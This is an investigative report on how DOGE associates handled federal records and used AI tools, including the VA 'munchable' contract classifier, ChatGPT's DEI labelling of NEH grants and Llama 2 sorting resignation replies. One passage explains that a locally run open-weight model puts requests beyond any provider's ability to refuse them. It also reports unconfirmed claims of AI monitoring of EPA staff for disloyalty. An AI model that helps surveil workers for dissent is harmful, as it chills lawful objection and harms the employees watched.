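A date of death in the Numident passes automatically into the Death Master File, which banks, employers, insurers and other government agencies use to find out who has died. If a living person is listed, their bank accounts and credit cards freeze, their benefits stop, and they can't work legally. To undo the entry, they have to go to a Social Security office and prove they are alive, and they could wait weeks for an appointment. The Hill's *Trump administration adds immigrant Social Security numbers to ‘death list’* calls the list the "Ineligible Master File".

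A White House official told reporters that the people on the list had criminal records or terrorist ties but offered no evidence. The list included a 13-year-old, and agency staff who checked some of the youngest names against the data they normally use found no sign of crimes. Elizabeth Huston, a White House spokeswoman, gave a broader aim, saying that removing the "monetary incentive" to stay would encourage people to "self deport".

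The agency removed the deaths from these people's records in early June 2025. On 23 June it added a special indicator instead, to show that they might have received their numbers properly but had no current immigration status. The inspector general decided not to look into the matter further. She had opened a review of wrongly recorded deaths, but it covered only 2020 to 2024.

Schofield also swore that Homeland Security sent a second list in late April, with 2.7 million names. A colleague checked a random sample of 25 and found that the great majority were citizens or lawful permanent residents, about two needed further investigation, and none were dead. A sample that small cannot give a precise error rate, but it is enough to show that the list was unfit for its purpose. Schofield's team refused to use it.

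Schofield says that in May his superior called Jon Koval, who had moved from Social Security's DOGE team to Homeland Security, and put him on speakerphone without telling him. Koval allegedly said that people marked as dead would either find life so difficult that they left the country or go to a Social Security office, which would lead to their detention. This is one witness's sworn account, though he says two others in the room heard the call.

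As far as Schofield knew when he retired in October 2025, the agency had not marked these people as dead. Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner in May 2025, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the agency had added no living people to the file since he arrived and did not plan to, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). This is consistent with Schofield's account, because the agency had entered the 6,231 deaths before Bisignano took office.

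The episode is the clearest case of DOGE associates at the agency using a record system to coerce people, and they did it without AI. Career staff in one office refused to enter the first list, but an official with authority over the computers had another office enter it within about a day. Career staff did stop, or at least delay, the much larger second list by reading 25 records.

### Berulis and the labour board

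The National Labor Relations Board handles disputes between employers and unions, and its case files contain confidential testimony. Daniel Berulis, who worked in the board's IT department, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE personnel had unlawfully entered its systems in March and that sensitive data had left the agency. A board spokesman said at the time that DOGE had not requested or received access, and that the board had investigated and found no breach. The board's inspector general then opened an investigation, NPR (2025) reported.

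A year later, GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) reported no evidence that DOGE staff used the board's systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. The staff had requested and received access but never collected their laptops. GAO's finding does not rule out what Berulis alleged, because the audit covered a period after the events he described, as his lawyers told Nextgov/FCW (2026). The inspector general's inquiry was still open when *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* was published later in 2026, so officials had neither confirmed his central allegation nor rebutted it for the dates he described.

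### Borges and the copied Social Security database

Charles Borges became Social Security's chief data officer, a career post, a week after Trump's inauguration. In August 2025 he told Congress that DOGE associates had made a live copy of the Numident in a cloud environment that the agency's security staff did not control. The Numident holds the name, birthplace, citizenship and parents' names of everyone who has ever applied for a Social Security card.

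His account is based on internal emails and forms. On 10 June 2025, four days after the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions on the DOGE team, John Solly asked for a cloud environment to hold Numident data. The stated aim was to improve how the agency exchanged records. The request soon grew to include full administrator access. Security staff rated it very high risk. They warned that the engineers would be able to open the data to the public internet, and that unauthorised access to the Numident would have a "catastrophic impact". They recommended keeping live data out of the environment, leaving the agency's infrastructure division in charge and getting formal security authorisation first.

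The agency granted administrator access on 24 June. The next day Michael Russo approved the transfer of live data. On 15 July Moghaddassi, by then chief information officer, wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and accepted the risk on the agency's behalf. To Borges's knowledge, nobody had met the conditions the security staff had recommended. When he asked what was happening, the agency's lawyers advised employees not to answer.

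Social Security denied the allegations and said that the data sat in a secure environment isolated from the internet. The agency's description and Borges's complaint could both be right. The environment was part of the agency's own Amazon cloud account, and Borges did not allege that an outsider had got in. He complained that no independent staff could see who was using the copy or what they did with it. His documents are strong evidence that DOGE's associates approved the transfer despite written warnings, but they don't show that any data leaked.

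Borges also reported that earlier, on the evening after Hollander's order reached the agency, career staff received instructions to restore access for two DOGE employees, with 42 access profiles in all. On 24 March, the security office revoked profiles that lacked proper requests.

### What the government corrected in January 2026

The government's own lawyers provided some of the strongest evidence about what happened to the data. The Social Security Administration began finding problems in records it obtained from October 2025, and told the Justice Department about them on 10 December. On 16 January 2026 the department filed the notice of corrections that Swift sent to the appeals court.

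Part of the notice concerns access that the agency had denied or left out, such as the searches of the Numident on the morning of 24 March. It also lists further access that team members had before the judge's order. Two members had access to a system that controlled employees' entry to buildings and computers, two had a data visualisation tool that could connect to other sources of personal records, and two could see more of the main data warehouse than the agency had said under oath.

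The more serious corrections concern data transfers. On 3 March 2025 a member of the agency's DOGE team emailed an encrypted file to Homeland Security and copied in Steve Davis and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. The agency believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but has not been able to open it. It does not know whether Davis or the other employee received the password. Dudek had sworn that DOGE, outside the agency's own team, never had access to its record systems. The agency maintains that this is still true because Davis received a file, not an account on those systems, though he could still have seen the data in the file if he had the password.

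From 7 to 17 March, team members also used links to share data through Cloudflare, an internet company whose servers the agency had not approved for its records. The agency could not determine what they had shared or whether the data were still on Cloudflare's servers. Russo had sworn that safeguards ensured no private or commercial servers were connected to the agency's systems.

The remaining disclosure was about elections. In March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two team members to analyse state voter rolls, with the stated aim of finding voter fraud and overturning election results in certain states. The government had told the court that the team was there to find fraud and modernise technology. One of the two members signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as a Social Security employee and returned it on 24 March, the day the agency assured the judge it had complied with her order. The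 agreement never went through the agency's procedure for sharing data. Emails suggested that the group might have wanted the members to match Social Security records to the voter rolls, but the agency had found no evidence that they gave the group any records. The agency referred the matter twice to the Office of Special Counsel under the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity.

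Democracy Forward (2026), which represented the unions, listed five earlier assurances that it considered untrue in light of the notice. The legal commentator Vladeck counted six material misrepresentations. The corrections are more reliable than most of what critics or officials said about DOGE in 2025 because they are admissions against the agency's interest. However, the agency's lawyers were passing on what it had told them, and its review was still under way.

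The notice does not settle Borges's allegation about the cloud copy of Social Security data. The Cloudflare transfers took place in March 2025, three months before the copying he described, and the notice never mentions the June copy. *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, published in November 2026 by the watchdog group American Oversight, is therefore wrong to suggest that the government had "seemingly confirmed" his account.

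### A thumb drive, and a denial from everyone involved

Another complaint reached Social Security's inspector general in January 2026. In *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data*, Kornfield, Dwoskin and Rein (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE software engineer told colleagues at his new employer, a government contractor, that he had the Numident and the Master Death File. The two files cover more than 500 million living and dead people. The engineer allegedly kept at least one file on a thumb drive and wanted help moving the data to his own computer so that he could remove personal details and use the rest at the company. He allegedly expected a presidential pardon if this turned out to be illegal.

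The engineer's lawyer denied all wrongdoing. The company said its two-day internal investigation did not substantiate the claims, and a Social Security spokesman called them false. A Social Security official said the engineer had turned in his laptop and lost his access when he left, but the complaint alleges that he kept both. The whistleblower does not claim that the engineer uploaded anything to the company's systems. The inspector general told Congress about the investigation in March, and House Democrats widened their own inquiry, as NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026) also reported. The open investigation shows only that the inspector general thought the claim worth examining.

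### Could the data have trained a private company's AI?

Musk controlled an AI company, xAI, while his associates had access to some of the most detailed records in the country. Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, argued in March 2025 that such records could give an AI company an extraordinary advantage. Companies train most models on internet text, which is full of errors and omits much of ordinary life. Government records are verified, cover almost everyone and run for decades. A company that could train its models on tax, payment and health records might predict markets or people's behaviour in ways its rivals could not. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, warned a House committee in June 2025 against taking data out of agencies and feeding it into AI systems.

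The White House denied that DOGE was supplying data for this purpose, and there is no good evidence that it did. Borges's lawyers mention the suspicion in one sentence and attribute it to a think tank article, not to anything Borges saw. Neither Schofield's disclosure nor the January corrections describe a transfer to an AI developer. The thumb-drive complaint comes closest, since it concerns a private company, but it does not say that the engineer planned to train a model.

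The type of data also counts against part of the theory. The Numident is a table of names, dates and numbers, so a language model would learn very little about writing or reasoning from it. Stanger's argument is stronger for models that predict who will repay a loan or fall ill, because the records would be much more useful to a company building one.

Using a model to process data is also different from training it on that data. An official who sends a contract to a commercial model for sorting discloses its contents to whoever runs the model, but the text does not change the model unless the company keeps it and later trains on it. The company's contract with the agency determines whether it may do so. Schneier's warning about feeding data to AI covers both practices, and careless disclosure is a risk even if nobody trains on the records.

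There is no known transfer of stolen records for AI training, but that is less reassuring than it would be if the agencies had kept good track of their data. Social Security could not say what its own team had put on Cloudflare. GAO could not determine how much access DOGE's teams had to more than 23 systems at four other agencies, because those agencies did not supply enough information (*Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected*, 2026). Training on stolen records therefore remains possible, but the suspicion is based only on motive and opportunity.

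### The links that remained

The connection between Social Security and SAVE was the most durable of DOGE's data projects because USCIS made it part of one of its existing services, and it never depended on DOGE's temporary organisation. Trump's March 2025 order also has no end date and no reference to DOGE, so any official whom he or an agency head designates can ask for access under it.

Some DOGE members stayed at Social Security after the team's name disappeared. By September 2025 they had moved into permanent jobs there, including the agency's top technology posts, according to *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025). Russo and Moghaddassi, who had approved the cloud copy, became joint chief information officers that month. Bisignano told Congress in June 2026 that he had since created two posts to manage the Numident, both held by career executives.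 In October the agency announced that it had corrected millions of records in the database as part of its anti-fraud work, though at least one group raised concerns about the changes, according to *SSA 'corrects' millions of Social Security Number database files* (Robles, 2026).

Homeland Security also uses voting records in what it calls the Unlawful Voter Initiative, in which USCIS officers search them for non-citizens. Secretary Markwayne Mullin planned to review voting logs too after the November 2026 elections. A whistleblower alleged that officers had only a few minutes to decide each case and used questionable data. American Oversight has sued to find out which databases the officers use.

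## AI tools used to choose contracts and grants to cancel

Trump ordered a review of contracts and grants in February 2025, and DOGE staff used language models for it in at least two agencies. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a DOGE engineer wrote a program that sorted contracts by whether the department could do without them. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and documentaries, a DOGE staff member asked ChatGPT whether grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Journalists obtained the VA program's code, and a lawsuit over the NEH grants produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so what the models contributed is known in fair detail.

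### A tool written in two days

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it pays contractors for much of the work of running them. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company called Gumroad, joined its DOGE team on 17 March 2025. He had no experience in health care or government and no formal training in AI. Trump had given agencies 30 days for the review, and more than half of that time had passed when Lavingia arrived. He finished the first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code.

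He told ProPublica (2025) that people could not have done the job by hand in time. He put the number of contracts at 90,000. The department's figure is 76,000, which would still have meant reviewing more than 2,500 a day for a month. His point about the deadline is reasonable, but it supports extending the deadline at least as much as it supports using AI.

ProPublica obtained the program's code and the contracts it had flagged, interviewed Lavingia, and showed the material to half a dozen experts on AI and government procurement. Lavingia had downloaded the contracts to his laptop. His program sent the first 10,000 characters of each one, about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model twice. The model first extracted key details, including the contract number and total value. It then used the same text to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could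 cancel.

Before each pass, the program also sent the model a system prompt, a general instruction on how to behave. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the prompt's opening lines. Lavingia asked for a short description of whom each contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. He then added a reminder that electronic medical record systems were not munchable if they directly supported patient care. That reminder had no use on the first pass, when the model was only gathering facts, and experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model.

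The 10,000-character limit was a more serious problem, because the first few pages of these contracts contain only sparse summary information. OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

### What counted as "munchable"

Lavingia's basic rule was that the model should flag any contract that didn't directly support patient care. He added several more rules, and ProPublica showed in a separate analysis of the prompt how much they left undefined.

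| What Lavingia asked for | What he left unclear | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Spare direct patient care | Whether this includes services a hospital needs before it can treat anyone | Flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Cancel work that VA staff could easily do themselves | Whether the VA had staff free to do it | Flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason |
| Cancel "soft services" | What makes a contract "non-essential" | Flagged many audit and compliance contracts |
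| Cancel DEI contracts | What DEI means | Flagged very few, probably because the opening pages rarely mention it |

The rule about in-house work was particularly odd because the VA had a hiring freeze and was aiming to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. Lavingia acknowledged that contractors might do some of these jobs better. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how governments use AI, said moving some of the work in-house could take people away from patient care.

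The prompt was also biased towards cancellation. Lavingia thought one block of rules probably dated from a session where someone at DOGE complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that when he clarified the prompt to correct past errors, it was always because the model had flagged too few contracts. Nobody seems to have made similar corrections for contracts it had flagged wrongly, so each revision was likely to make the list longer.

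### How a safety contract got onto the list

One of the flagged contracts paid for preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three in Maryland. Employees use these lifts to reposition patients during care. The contract described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients" and required proper maintenance and inspection.

The model labelled every field for this contract "not found". Either the description came after the first 10,000 characters or the model failed to extract it. The model still flagged the contract, on the grounds that there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and on the assumption that the contract was for administrative or related support services.

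Lavingia's program assessed contracts even when information was missing, whereas a clerk would have looked for the rest of the contract. Because he had told the model to flag anything that didn't directly support patient care, missing information counted in favour of cancelling.

The model also got contract values badly wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. The program didn't need a model for these figures, because accurate ones were available in public databases such as USASpending.

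Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values, which is believable because anyone who sorted the spreadsheet would notice the same amount a thousand times. The mistake about the ceiling lifts is harder to catch because the model's reason was plausible, and a reviewer would have had to open the contract to find out that it was wrong.

### Who decided at the VA

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 overall, and ProPublica could match at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the tool's list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop better cancer treatments. Another was for analyzing blood samples for a VA research project.

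Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not given Congress or the public a detailed account of what it had cancelled. Even if all of the nearly 600 cancelled contracts had been on the tool's list, more than 1,400 flagged contracts would still have been in force. A match doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellation, since DOGE was already picking out VA contracts before Lavingia arrived.

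Lavingia said his role was to put the "munchable" contracts at the top of a list and give it to VA employees. Others decided what to cancel, and he said nobody ended a contract "without human review". He also told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". He said the department cancelled or reduced a contract only after multiple reviews by its own employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He also said it would not end services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan.

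It is much less clear how thorough those reviews were. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who had made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before the tool existed, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to one sentence of no more than 255 characters. If the later reviews worked the same way, the VA's experts were still involved but had very little chance to correct the list.

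Scott Amey, general counsel at the Project On Government Oversight, said the VA's stonewalling left no confidence that it had checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful or duplicative, ProPublica reported. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their effect on veterans. They said DOGE's use of AI added a new level of unease, according to ProPublica.

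On this evidence, the model ranked the contracts and gave reasons, and people made the decisions. But the tool replaced human judgement at an earlier step, when deciding which contracts deserved suspicion. Contracting officers, and the doctors, nurses and engineers who use a service, know far more about that than anyone could learn from the first few pages of a contract. This first judgement matters a great deal in a hurried review, because somebody has to defend a contract at the top of the list, while one at the bottom is kept by default.

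Some of the tool's flaws would be easy to fix. A better model could read the whole contract, and a database could supply the price. But Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury under President Obama, said even a person would find it hard to work out whether a price was reasonable. A reviewer also needs to know things the contract doesn't contain, such as whether a ward could manage without the service or whether staff could take it over. To get good answers from any model, the VA would have had to collect that knowledge from its staff first, which would have taken longer than two days.

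Lavingia published a version of the code online in late March. According to his blog, Musk approved. Some contractors then wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. DOGE dismissed him after he gave an interview to the magazine Fast Company. VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the tool.

The department also planned to automate its own employees' work. In March 2025, DOGE officials proposed consolidating the benefits claims department by relying more on AI. In an email to DOGE that month, a senior VA official wrote that a small pilot had processed 3 percent of recent disability claims in under 30 days, compared with an average of 130 days. The official hoped to raise that share to 30 percent and eventually to all but the most complex claims.

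### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The fullest account of the humanities grant cancellations is the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), filed in court by the groups that sued over them. It presents the plaintiffs' side, but it cites emails, spreadsheets and sworn depositions for almost every point, and the judge later ruled for the plaintiffs.

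NEH awarded grants slowly and carefully. Outside experts reviewed each application, the agency's programme officers evaluated it, and an advisory council considered it before the final decision. NEH rarely took back a grant unless the recipient had broken the rules or strayed from the approved project, and it had never before ended hundreds at once.

The agency's own staff made the first attempt to sort the grants by their politics, without using AI. Trump had ordered agencies to identify spending on DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", so the staff reviewed the grants awarded since 2021 and rated the risk of each as high, medium or low, or "N/A" if they saw none. They gave a "high" rating to a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the rural Midwest, partly because it discussed racial discrimination.

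On 12 March 2025 NEH's chair left "at the direction of President Trump", according to the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026). Michael McDonald, the agency's general counsel, became acting chair and that day met Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh from DOGE's team for small agencies. Both were officially employees of the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing. Neither had worked in government before, and Fox had never run a grant programme or judged a humanities project.

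To prepare for the meeting, Fox had searched public grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", but not "white" or "heterosexual", and sorted the grants he found into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

After the meeting, the agency sent over its staff's ratings, which marked 1,162 grants "N/A". Fox entered each of these grants' descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI. He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI or check how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

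A history book can easily meet the "at all" standard. ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. It also answered yes for an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. It flagged a project to digitise anatomical flap books, whose paper layers lift to show the inside of the body, on the ground that the project promoted inclusivity in digitisation. The plaintiffs found no case in which it had flagged a grant for being about white people, men or another majority group.

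ChatGPT gave quick answers to a vague question, and Fox agreed with them, so a misunderstanding by the model does not fully explain what happened. Fox testified that he counted any grant about a particular minority as DEI. He defended the label on the Colfax documentary because the film focused on "a specific race, here being Black".

He then combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. The spreadsheet listed every grant that staff had rated at any risk, high or low, as a plain yes. A column headed "DEI Rationale" contained either a note that NEH had identified the DEI connection or ChatGPT's sentence, copied word for word. McDonald testified that he hadn't known the sentences came from ChatGPT. They often made no sense to him, and he did not think this was an appropriate way to pick grants for termination.

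### What a "no" was worth

DOGE also cancelled most of the roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged as DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these grants were wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. They let McDonald and Adam Wolfson, who ran the agency's programmes, suggest exceptions, but only for grants about the American Revolution or grants whose cancellation would reflect badly on the administration. No grant labelled DEI could be an exception.

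About 40 grants survived in all. If DOGE followed its own rule, they all came from the 400 that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged for DEI, so roughly nine in ten of those 400 lost their funding anyway.

ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for cancellations that two people had already largely decided on. On 12 March, before Fox had the staff's ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of grants awarded under Biden and suggested that the agency could presumably claw back any money it had not yet paid out. McDonald understood that DOGE wanted a clean slate. ChatGPT's answers had some effect, because a yes removed a grant's small chance of a reprieve. But the recipients never saw its reasons. Their letters instead cited an executive order that covered functions not required by law and did not mention NEH.

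ChatGPT didn't save DOGE much work. At two minutes each, one person could have read all 1,162 project descriptions in a working week. Scholars had judged these projects worth funding, and the agency's staff had then reviewed them again and found nothing that conflicted with Trump's orders. DOGE overrode both groups on the basis of a 120-character sentence from ChatGPT about each project.

McDonald objected on 1 April, writing to Fox that the grants marked "N/A" were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He urged Fox to spare them but accepted that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They had been hurrying him with emails about "pressure from the top", and Cavanaugh admitted under oath that the urgency was a tactic, saying DOGE tried to act quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations".

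Fox drafted the termination letters with a DOGE lawyer and put McDonald's name at the bottom. He sent them to more than 1,400 organisations and individuals from an email account he controlled outside the agency's official system. NEH's chief information officer later apologised to grant holders linked to Dartmouth College and told them the staff "didn't realize it was happening". Sending the letters this way did more than using ChatGPT to keep career staff out of the decision, because they couldn't delay letters they didn't know about.

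Cavanaugh testified that Steve Davis, who had hired him, was in effect his manager and had first told him to focus on NEH. Each week he reported to Davis and other DOGE leaders the savings from the contracts and grants his team had ended.

### The lawsuit and the May 2026 ruling

The American Historical Association, the Modern Language Association and the American Council of Learned Societies sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and several scholars filed a similar case eleven days later, and Judge Colleen McMahon handled the two together. In July 2025 she suspended the cancellation of the scholars' grants and barred the agency from giving that money to anyone else while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

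The government at first produced only 23 documents from NEH to explain how it had ended some 1,400 grants. In December McMahon ordered the government to hand over DOGE's material as well and to let the plaintiffs question the people involved. Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson gave depositions in January 2026.

Some of the evidence may be permanently lost. McDonald testified that he had set messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves after a few days. Cavanaugh had also used Signal to send DOGE's leaders his weekly tallies of cancelled grants. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. They also put videos of the depositions online. McMahon ordered them to take the videos down in March but lifted the restriction about two weeks later because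 the government hadn't shown a specific and serious harm.

On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled for the plaintiffs. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by discriminating against grant holders for their viewpoints and their perceived connection to the Biden administration. She found that it had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by race, sex, religion and other traits without a legitimate reason. According to CBS News, she also found that Congress had given DOGE's officials no authority to end the grants. She ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and permanently barred it from enforcing them.

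McMahon also criticised the government for using AI to identify grants to cut and then blaming the AI for what it recommended, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). That criticism seems right, because Fox chose the question, left the key term undefined and accepted the answers, which makes the government as responsible for the labels as if he had written them himself. The finding about authority would apply equally if Fox had sorted the grants without AI.

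The government appealed on 6 July 2026. On 5 August McMahon ordered that 2.5 percent of the grant money be withheld in case the plaintiffs' lawyers are entitled to a share, and she postponed a final ruling on their fees until the appeals are over. The scholarly associations have appealed separately over the offices and programmes that NEH closed, which the May ruling did not restore, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026).

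### The Education Department's spending data

DOGE's use of AI at the Education Department came earlier, but there is far less evidence about it. The Washington Post reported in February 2025, citing two people who knew of the work, that DOGE staff had fed the department's data into AI software accessed through Microsoft's cloud service. The data reportedly included internal financial records and personal details of people who manage grants. DOGE aimed to examine all of the department's spending, including contracts, grants and travel.

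Nothing comparable to Lavingia's code or Fox's spreadsheet is public. Without a prompt, a list of results or sworn testimony, it is impossible to tell whether a model recommended particular cuts, added up spending by category or only helped people search the files. The department cancelled a large batch of research contracts within days of the report, but the timing alone does not show that the software picked them.

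## AI tools used on employees and regulations

DOGE's staff also used AI, or planned to use it, on federal employees and regulations. Released documents describe the work on regulations in detail. The evidence about employees is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed officials, and some of the best-known claims concern plans that may never have been carried out.

### Sorting the replies to "Fork in the Road"

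On 28 January 2025, OPM emailed federal employees a resignation offer with the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had already used for an ultimatum to Twitter's staff. By late February, about 75,000 employees had replied "resign" to accept. Wired reported that DOGE sorted the replies with Llama 2, Meta's language model. According to *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters*, Mezha's summary of that report, DOGE ran the model on local machines, so the messages did not travel over the internet.

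A simple text search can find the word "resign", but a language model is more useful for less clear replies, such as a question about pensions or an angry refusal that contains the word. Misreading one of these replies could matter a great deal to the employee, but DOGE has not published its prompt or any check of the results.

ITC.ua's *DOGE Musk used someone else's AI to check officials* points out that DOGE did not need Meta's permission to use Llama 2. Meta publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. Meta never receives the requests, whereas ChatGPT requests go to OpenAI, which can refuse them or close the account. Meta's licence forbids some uses, but Meta would have to find out about a breach before it could act, and the downloaded copy would keep working in the meantime. Running the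 model locally kept employees' messages away from outside companies, but it also meant that no outside company could see the requests and refuse them.

### Did AI judge the "five things" replies?

When OPM sent its "five things" request on 22 February, Musk wrote on X that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. OPM's message did not contain that threat, and two days later the agency told departments that replying was voluntary.

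NBC News, citing three people with knowledge of the system, reported the same day that DOGE would feed the replies to a language model to determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The sources said this was why OPM had asked for no links or attachments. The deadline for replies had not yet passed, so the story, republished by NBC Bay Area as *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, described what the sources expected to happen.

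Musk denied that a large language model (LLM) would assess the replies. "No LLM needed here," he wrote. He called the email a check on whether employees "had a pulse", according to Baio in *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*. In *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?*, OPM's acting director, Ezell (2025), told employees to send their answers to their agency's leadership, with a copy to OPM, and left the review to the agencies. The memo's instructions for handling the replies did not mention a central AI assessment.

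The best later evidence comes from Scott Kupor, who became OPM's director in July 2025. In an interview that month, FedScoop's *OPM’s Scott Kupor*, he described the use of AI on the replies as "very light". He thought there had probably been some summarising but was not sure there had been any deep analysis. OPM had mostly forwarded the replies to agencies that wanted them. Kupor was not at OPM in February, so his account is secondhand, but he had no obvious reason to invent the use of AI. FedScoop's *OPM officially sunsets ‘five bullets’ emails for federal workers* treated his answer as partial confirmation of the earlier reports. OPM stopped collecting the replies in August 2025.

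AI probably summarised some of the replies, but there is no good evidence that anyone used a model to judge whether an employee's job was necessary. By May 2025, when the Pentagon dropped its weekly "five things" email requirement, no one had publicly cited a reply or a failure to reply as grounds for firing or disciplining an employee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Drops Weekly ‘Five Things’ Email Requirement*.

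Later writers have nevertheless reported the plan as something that happened. The law professor Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, states that DOGE used AI to assess whether the work was mission-critical. Tech Policy Press' *Musk, AI, and the Weaponization of Administrative Error* wrongly attributes to Wired a finding that Llama 2 classified the weekly lists of accomplishments. Wired's finding was about the resignation offer, and ITC.ua reports no evidence that DOGE used Llama 2 on the later emails.

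The replies would have been poor evidence for a model to use in judging jobs anyway, because differences between them would have reflected each agency's instructions more than the value of anyone's work. The FBI, the State Department and the Defense Department told their staff not to answer. Health and Human Services warned employees that "malign foreign actors" might read what they wrote, and managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave staff sample answers.

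### The monitoring claim at the EPA

The most serious allegation about employees is that DOGE used AI to look for disloyalty. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump's appointees at the EPA had told managers that Musk's team was introducing AI to monitor staff. They said it would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, including in Microsoft Teams chats and video calls. Two people described these conversations, and a third familiar with the agency had heard much the same. One manager reportedly warned colleagues, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

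Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used the software, according to KSL's copy of its story, *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. The sources knew what the appointees had told managers, but the appointees could have been exaggerating or mistaken.

The EPA at first acknowledged that it was "looking at AI" to improve its administration, but said it was not using AI in making personnel decisions with DOGE. That left open whether anyone was using AI to read messages. A spokesperson then called the Reuters report "categorically false", according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's DOGE Goons Accused of Using Secret Weapon*. The claim remains unconfirmed, and PEER, a group that supports public employees in environmental agencies, has since requested records that would show whether the EPA uses AI to analyse staff communications.

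Such monitoring would not be technically difficult. A program can send a model chat messages as easily as contracts, and ask whether the writer sounds hostile to the president. It would also flag many harmless jokes and complaints. But the warning could affect employees even if the software never existed. Officials who doubt that an order is lawful usually talk to a colleague or a lawyer before they refuse it, and they may not do so in writing if they think someone is searching their messages for dissent. The EPA had already put nearly 600 employees on leave that year, so its staff had reason to take the warning seriously.

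### AutoRIF and automation without AI

AutoRIF, which reports of "automated firing" often lump together with DOGE's AI tools, is named after "reduction in force", the government's term for a layoff. The software is an update of a decades-old Pentagon program that agencies had rarely used in recent years, according to The Independent's *DOGE plans to roll out new software to speed up job cuts*. Wired reported in February 2025 that DOGE engineers were modifying it. By May, OPM's developers, directed by Musk and DOGE officials, had finished the new version and renamed it the Workforce Reshaping Tool, according to a Reuters story carried by Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government to Use Software for Rapid Layoffs* (2025).

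The program mainly produces a retention register, a ranked list of who stays and who goes. An agency first decides which part of the organisation to cut and groups similar jobs together. The program then ranks the employees in each group under federal rules, by type of appointment, veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. Some employees who lose their positions have a right to "bump" or "retreat" into another job, which may displace someone else and require working through the list again.

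Generating these registers is tedious for a person and easy for ordinary software. The program adds up years and applies a formula, and it should give the same answer every time. A language model would be a poor choice because the rules are already precise and the model might break them. OPM's *Reductions in Force*, the agency's page on its layoff services, describes the Workforce Reshaping Tool as an automated way to generate these registers and does not mention AI. Kunkler's *Seems a bit DOGE-y* (2025), written while the work was still under way, reports that the privacy group EPIC thought it unclear how DOGE had changed the program.

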